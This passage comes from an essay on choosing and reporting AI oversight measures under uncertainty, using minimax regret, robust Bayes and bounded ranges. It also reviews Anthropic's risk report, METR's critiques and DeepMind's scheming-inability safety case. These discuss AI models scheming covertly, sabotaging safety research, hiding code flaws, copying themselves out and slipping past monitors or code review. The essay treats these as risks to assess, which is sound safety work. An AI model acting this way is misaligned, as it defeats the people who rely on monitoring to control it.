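If the company chooses the two thirds at random, it also gets a randomised trial. Suppose that after 10,000 tasks, 95% of those with the method and 90% of the others end well. The estimated benefit is 5 points, with a 95% margin of about 1.1 points either way. The company can then use the method on every task. The planner applies the rule again to the latest range in each period, which Manski calls adaptive diversification. The split already limits regret in the first period, so the company doesn't have to sacrifice early tasks to learn. However, it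 stops learning once every task gets the method, so it may want to keep a small random group without it.

Manski reports that people accept diversification in investment but often object to it when humans receive the treatments, because it treats equals unequally. A customer whose unchecked payment went wrong might make the same complaint. Every customer started with the same chance of a check, but only some got one.

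The two-thirds answer is less definite when the company has to estimate the range from a sample. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove that if the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest possible maximum regret. All of them lead to partial adoption for at least some data, but the share adopted can differ between rules for the same data. Because partial adoption can be hard to carry out, Montiel Olea and colleagues identify the rule that uses it least often. In one of their applications, that rule leads to partial adoption only when the estimated bounds include both gains and losses, and not always then. They also show that maximin, in their setting, means keeping the status quo regardless of the data.

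The result also depends on how regret is measured. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares the regret, which gives large regrets more weight, and finds that the best rule is then always fractional, no matter how narrow the range is.

### When partial adoption fails

Some choices can't be split. Manski contrasts a health agency, which can give different treatments to different patients, with a doctor who must pick one treatment for one patient. A developer deciding whether to use an oversight method throughout a single training run is in the doctor's position. The minimax-regret choice is then to adopt the method if U is larger than L, that is, if the midpoint is above zero. Here the developer adopts it, with a largest regret of 5 points instead of 3.3. Adopting the method with probability two thirds would lower the largest *expected* regret to 3.3,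 but the developer would still train its one model either entirely with the method or entirely without it.

Partial adoption also gives little protection if a single failure does irreversible harm. Suppose one task in 1,000 would cause a disaster without the method, and none would with it. Over 10,000 tasks without the method, a disaster is almost certain. If the method covers two thirds of them, the other 3,333 still have a 96% chance of causing at least one. The formula for δ adds up gains and losses task by task, which is wrong when the first failure does all the damage.

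A fixed cost can also make splitting worse than not building the monitor at all. If building it costs the equivalent of 5 points across all tasks, however few it covers, the largest regret is 6.7 points for the best split and 5 points for not building. The formula also assumes that tasks don't affect each other, so it fails if agents without oversight share their cheats with monitored agents.

### The Bayesian objection

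Many statisticians and economists think a decision needs a single probability distribution, and that worst-case rules only hide the one a person is using. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, the economist Sims (2001) objects that maximin violates the sure-thing principle. Roughly, the principle is that if someone would prefer an option however an uncertain fact turned out, they should prefer it before finding out. Someone who applies maximin afresh to each choice may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Sims accepts that worst-case calculations can be a useful shortcut or a way to question one's beliefs, but thinks they may imply beliefs that people would reject if they saw them written down.

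The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes an example from Adam Elga that shows how judging options one at a time can go wrong. A coin has an unknown bias. One bet loses 10 if it lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and a second bet does the reverse. Under maximin, one would refuse each bet on its own, but accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. A company could make the same mistake by rejecting two monitors separately when each makes up for the other's failures. Assessing them together avoids this.

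Minimax regret can be inconsistent in a different way. Suppose the method must cover all tasks or none, and only the two extreme benefits are possible, a loss of 5 points or a gain of 10. The company adopts the method because its largest regret is 5, compared with 10 for not adopting it. Now a vendor offers a second method, which would gain 8 points if the first loses 5, and lose 10 points if the first gains 10. The largest regret is now 13 for the first method, 20 for the second and still 10 for using neither. The company therefore drops the first method because of an alternative it doesn't want either. Given this weakness, a company using the rule should be careful about which alternatives it considers.

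### Why the prior decides

The main reply to the Bayesian is that the data never correct the prior within the range. Suppose two managers agree that the benefit is either −5 or +10 points. One gives +10 a probability of 30%, for an expected benefit of −0.5, and the other gives it 40%, for an expected benefit of +1. They disagree about whether to adopt the method, and more records of the same kind would not bring them closer. Kitagawa and Martinalli note that a Bayesian decision depends on this part of the prior even with unlimited data. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) reaches the same conclusion, that the data determine only the range, so a person's beliefs within it depend on the prior.

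This objection would not apply if the managers had good grounds for their probabilities, such as results from many similar methods. Ignoring that evidence would be wasteful. But Dominitz and Manski argue that when data are missing, there is often little credible basis for choosing a prior. A uniform prior doesn't solve this, since it is also a specific claim about the benefit.

### Using a set of priors

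Robust Bayes is a middle position that replaces the single prior with a set of priors. The company finds each option's highest expected regret under any prior in the set, then chooses the option for which this value is lowest.

Suppose the managers' probabilities for +10 range from 25% to 50%. The method has a positive expected benefit only if that probability is above one third, so they disagree about whether to expect a gain, and the best share of tasks to use it on is again two thirds. If their probabilities instead range from 40% to 70%, they all expect a gain, and the company uses the method on every task. The managers only need to agree on whether the probability is above one third.

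*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) uses a single prior for what data can reveal and allows every possible prior for the rest. It finds that partial adoption can be the best choice even after the data are in. A company with a single prior would make the same choice whether it fixed its rule before seeing the data or decided afterward, but with a set of priors the two choices can differ.

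The set also shouldn't be too broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a set that includes every probability from 0% to 100% for a hypothesis will generally still include them all after any amount of evidence. This is a good reason to use an ordinary prior for anything the company can learn from its records.

### How much evidence to demand

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner's 1953 argument from inductive risk starts from the premise that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. Whoever accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argued that this judgment should depend on how bad a mistake would be.

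In the example, if wrongly adopting the method loses 5 points and wrongly rejecting it misses a gain of 10, adoption has a positive expected benefit once the probability of a gain exceeds 5 / (5 + 10), or one third. The company might instead be deciding whether to remove human review. If removing it wrongly would lose the equivalent of 90 points and keeping it wrongly would waste 10, then by the same formula the company should be at least 90% sure that removal is safe.

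Conventional statistical tests don't make this adjustment. Manski notes that medical trials usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is, regardless of how much harm each mistake would do. He proposes using regret, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its size. With the losses above, a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the method gives an expected loss of 0.25 points, while a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it gives an expected loss of 2 points. A test with those error rates would require far too much evidence before recommending the method.

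People disagree about who should set the standard of evidence. Rudner thought scientists could not avoid setting it, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave acceptance to others. *Inductive Risk* accepts that evidence can't determine how much evidence is enough, but argues that letting values set the threshold would probably weaken the justification for scientific conclusions. In Manski's approach, society decides what counts as a good outcome and researchers work out which states of the world are possible, so nobody has to accept a single hypothesis before acting.

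That division is hard to maintain. Hicks's review of the collection *Exploring Inductive Risk* describes a chapter by Havstad and Brown that criticises two models of climate advice in which scientists defer value-laden decisions to policymakers. In the running example, if a researcher assumes that the hidden difference between reviewed and unreviewed tasks is at most 4 points, the benefit is between 1 and 9 points, and every rule here favours reviewing everything if review is free. If the limit is 10 points, the benefit is between −5 and +12 points, and the rules may disagree. A researcher who reports only the first range has largely made the decision for the managers. The managers should decide how serious each mistake would be, but they also need to see how the choice changes with the limit.

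## How to state what is known

Most people who rely on a figure for how much oversight helps will never see the analysis behind it. Whoever reports the figure therefore has to state what it covers and which assumptions it depends on.

### A complete claim

The table lists the parts of a defensible claim, filled in for the running example.

| Part | Entry (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The task ends without a serious fault, according to scorers who don't know which tasks had review |
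| Tasks | All 10,000 tasks that the agents finished in March |
| Comparator | No review |
| Versions | Version 3 of the agent, and the review guidelines of 1 February |
| Data | Reviewed: 3,800 ended well, 200 had a serious fault. Not reviewed: 5,400 ended well, 600 had a serious fault |
| Background assumptions | The scores are correct, and reviewing one task doesn't change another's result |
| Assumption 1 | Without review, the reviewed tasks would have ended well 80% to 90% of the time. Support: before the company had any review, these types of task failed 6 points more often than the types staff now leave alone |
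| Assumption 2 | With review, the unreviewed tasks would end well at least 95% of the time. Support: the reviewers' opinion |
| Range | −56 to +44 points with neither assumption, +5 to +12 with both |
| Breakdown value | Given assumption 1, the lowest benefit reaches zero if the rate in assumption 2 is 8.3 points lower, at about 87% |
| Sampling error | About 1 point either way at each end of the range |
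| Evidence that would change the claim | Review of a random sample of the tasks that staff would leave alone. If fewer than 87% end well, the data no longer show that review helps |

Listing the assumptions separately lets readers see what each one contributes. Assumption 1 alone gives a range of −52 to +12 points, so it mainly lowers the upper bound. Assumption 2 alone gives a range of +1 to +44. The conclusion that review helps on average therefore depends on assumption 2, which is supported only by the reviewers' opinion. If the company can run one more study, it should test that assumption.

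Some managers may believe the opposite, that staff pick tasks that are quick to check and unlikely to fail. The two beliefs need separate branches.

| Assumptions (invented example) | Lowest benefit | Highest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | −56 | +44 |
| Hidden difference of at most 10 points, in either direction | −5 | +12 |
| Branch A: staff pick riskier tasks | +5 | +44 |
| Branch A, with a hidden difference of at most 10 points | +5 | +12 |
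| Branch B: staff pick safer tasks | −56 | +5 |
| Branch B, with a hidden difference of at most 10 points | −5 | +5 |

A company that can't decide between branches A and B should report the range that covers both, which is −5 to +12 points with the 10-point limit. Combining the lowest benefit from branch A with the highest from branch B would give exactly 5 points, but the branches contradict each other unless staff choose as if at random.

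For a reader with one minute, the company could write:

> If staff pick the riskier tasks for review and the hidden difference is at most 10 points, reviewing every task in March would have raised the share that ended without a serious fault by 5 to 12 percentage points compared with no review. If they pick the safer tasks, the range is −5 to +5 points. Without these assumptions, the records are consistent with any change from −56 to +44 points.

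The bare claim "review improves outcomes by 5 points" is shorter but harder to prove wrong, because it leaves out the assumptions. If a later trial finds a benefit of 1 point, someone defending the claim can reply that it was about other tasks or an older agent. The range of 5 to 12 points comes with stated assumptions, and at least one of them must be false if a trial on tasks like those in March finds a benefit of 1 point with a small margin of error.

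### Why the assumptions come first

The company should write down its assumptions before anyone compares the two groups. Suppose an analyst sees the 5-point gap first and then decides that the hidden difference is at most 4 points. The estimated benefit is then between 1 and 9 points, and review appears to help. If the gap had been 2 points, the same analyst could have chosen a limit of 1 point and reached the same conclusion. An analyst who works this way will find that review helps whenever the gap is positive, so the limit adds nothing. If the analyst had fixed the limit at 4 points in advance, a gap of 2 points would have given a range of −2 to +6, which includes zero.

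Assumptions may still have to change, for example if the data contradict them or staff explain how they really choose. The company can then publish the old and new versions with their dates. METR (2026) similarly published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, one of the original text and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the first.

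### Anthropic's graded argument

Published claims about AI risk rarely look like the table above. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* of August 2026, which contains the monitoring argument discussed in "Several layers of oversight", grades its conclusions in words. Its section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, as of 15 July 2026. The section assesses whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. The report lists eight pathways, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code, and a model copying itself to outside computers.

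Anthropic divides the risk from these pathways among three kinds of misalignment. The risk from each kind is roughly the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, times the chance that nothing stops it.

| Kind of misalignment | Existence and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Observed, but expected harm is "low" (Claim 2) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist (Claim 3) | "Somewhat likely" (Claim 6) |
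| Unknown, severe and limited to certain contexts | Expected harm is "low" (Claim 4) | "Likely" (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is good enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the overall grade for misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

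Breaking the risk down like this is useful because a critic can point to the step they doubt. The verbal grades are less useful because two readers could agree with every grade in the report and still reach very different estimates of the risk. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance of unknown pervasive misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 70% chance that someone mitigates it. That reader puts the chance of unmitigated misalignment at 1% × 30% = 0.3%. Another reader takes the same words to mean 10% and 55%, and gets 10% × 45% = 4.5%, which is 15 times as high.

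The rows of the table also share an assumption, Claim 1, which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If Claim 1 is false, the absence of observed sabotage is much weaker evidence that models are safe. In an invented example, Claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true, and the chance of pervasive misalignment is 1% if it is true and 20% if it is false. The overall chance is then 0.9% + 2.0% = 2.9%, and most of it comes from the case in which Claim 1 is false. Anthropic lists the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than expected among the limitations of its argument.

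### METR's reviews

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

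The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but redacted nothing.

METR's agreement that the risk is low is therefore little evidence that oversight works. Two hypothetical companies could each have a 0.05% chance of a catastrophe. At the first, the chance without safeguards would be 0.1%, and the safeguards prevent half of catastrophes. At the second, it would be 10%, and the safeguards prevent 99.5%. The benefit of the safeguards is 0.05 percentage points at the first company and 9.95 points at the second, but both would get the same grade for risk. If the first company built a model as dangerous as the second company's, and its safeguards still prevented only half of catastrophes, its risk would rise to 5%.

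METR's earlier review of the February report also separated the conclusion from the argument for it. Anthropic had graded the risk from automated research as "very low". METR agreed with the grade, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

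In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A single grade can't express both judgments. A report could instead give an estimated range for how much AI had sped up research and show how much of that range lay above the threshold.

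### Which parts could become ranges

Some steps in Anthropic's argument depend on rates the company could measure. It could report the share of internal traffic its monitors read, the share of planted attempts they catch, and the rate of known misbehaviour in a random sample of transcripts. Each figure would have a sampling error, and unread traffic would widen the range as it does in "Bounds that use the data alone".

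When answers to a staff survey are missing, the result can be stated as a range. METR found that Anthropic's February report had counted one missing answer as a "no". If nine of ten people in a hypothetical survey answer "no" and the tenth doesn't reply, the share who would say "yes" is between 0% and 10%, rather than exactly 0%. METR also criticised the real survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and a range would not fix those problems.

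Claim 3 is only partly measurable. It relies on an alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations meant to reveal whether a model is misaligned. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the main disagreement was about how sensitive that assessment is. Anthropic has deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, so it could measure how many of them the assessment catches.

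Suppose it catches 80% and never raises a false alarm. If q is the chance that a model was misaligned before the assessment, the chance after it passes is

(q × 20%) / (q × 20% + 1 − q)

The result is 0.2% if q is 1% and 7.9% if q is 30%, and without a limit on q it could be anything. The experiment can't determine q, and misalignment that arises by accident may be harder to catch than the kind Anthropic trained in.

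Other parts have no useful range. Estimating how many pathways Claim 7 misses would require a sample of all possible pathways, which doesn't exist. Expected harm also has no upper bound unless Anthropic sets a maximum on the harm it counts. Anthropic could instead estimate the chance of a catastrophe above a stated size, but it would still need assumptions about events that have never happened.

A word such as "low" may be the most honest description of these parts, as long as readers can tell it is a judgment. Giving Claim 7 a probability of 97% would make the argument look more exact without adding any evidence.

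### DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances).
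- Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the argument for about a day a week over three months. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. But they found that important terms had no definition:

- *Severe harm.* The safety case doesn't define it. Elsewhere, DeepMind has described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident.
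- *The system.* The case doesn't specify whether the "AI model" includes tools, long-term memory and guardrails.
- *Internal deployment.* This could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- *How long the case stays valid.* DeepMind is working to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe, but the case doesn't state what change would invalidate it.

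These gaps correspond to the outcome, version, tasks and evidence rows of the template. Without those rows, two people could accept the same safety case and disagree about whether it covers a particular use.

The reviewers also questioned DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind argues from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It labels its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found neither, only a short comparison with how companies oversee their staff.

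Two incidents have been offered as counterexamples to the claim that causing serious harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

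The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were also accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant only that oversight stops deliberate sabotage. The case would then need evidence for that narrower claim.

Someone could test the claim by planting harmful changes in code and counting how many of them ordinary review catches. If review caught 95 of 100, to use a hypothetical figure, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through at that rate. The word "cannot" would then be wrong, and the safety case would also need a limit on the number of attempts.

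### Objections to reporting ranges

One objection is that readers will ignore a range. A busy manager may remember only the midpoint, or decide that −5 to +12 means nobody knows anything. The analyst can help by stating the risks of each option across the range, as in "Deciding when the range includes zero", though some readers may still misunderstand.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking that decision-makers understand the argument for a system's safety before they approve it. They would have to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument, and predict what follows from it. They would also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. In the running example, a manager might have to predict what happens to the range if assumption 2 is false. Barrett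 and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company but haven't yet tried the tests on real decision-makers, so it isn't clear whether the tests would work.

Another objection is that people can game a range by choosing convenient assumptions. A vendor could report only branch A and claim a benefit of at least 5 points. A company that wants to keep a harmful review process could choose assumptions so weak that the range always includes zero, then say that nobody has shown any harm. Fixing the assumptions in advance makes both tricks harder, though a determined vendor could still choose a convenient set beforehand.

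A better protection is to publish enough data for others to apply their own assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work. In the running example, a reader needs only four counts (3,800, 200, 5,400 and 600) to calculate every range in this section under their own assumptions.

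Companies will often refuse to publish sensitive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table describing important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says often had several plausible readings.

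Cotra also doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk of losing control even a few months ahead, because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. That is a good reason not to put a narrow range on the chance of catastrophe, but a weaker reason not to give a range for the benefit of reviewing last March's tasks, whose outcomes the company has already recorded.

The most serious objection is that a careful list of assumptions may give false comfort if the one that fails isn't on it. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed one because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes another case, in which a gap in a safety classifier went unnoticed for eleven months. After discovering the gap, Anthropic raised its past risk grade for chemical and biological weapons of known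 kinds.

A rough calculation shows how much an unlisted failure could matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something missing from the company's list is wrong, in which case the benefit could be anything from −100 to +100 points. The average benefit is then between

(95% × 5) − 5 = −0.25 points and (95% × 12) + 5 = +16.4 points

so the range of +5 to +12 no longer rules out harm. If an unlisted failure could change outcomes by at most 10 points either way, the range would be about +4.3 to +11.9. The company has no data from which to choose between these limits, so it should report the calculation separately from its main range.

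It could also record how often its ranges turn out to be right. Suppose it publishes 20 ranges over several years, later runs a large randomised trial on the same kind of tasks for each, and finds that only 12 contain the trial's result. Readers would then know that its lists of assumptions tend to leave something out, and could treat its next range with more caution.
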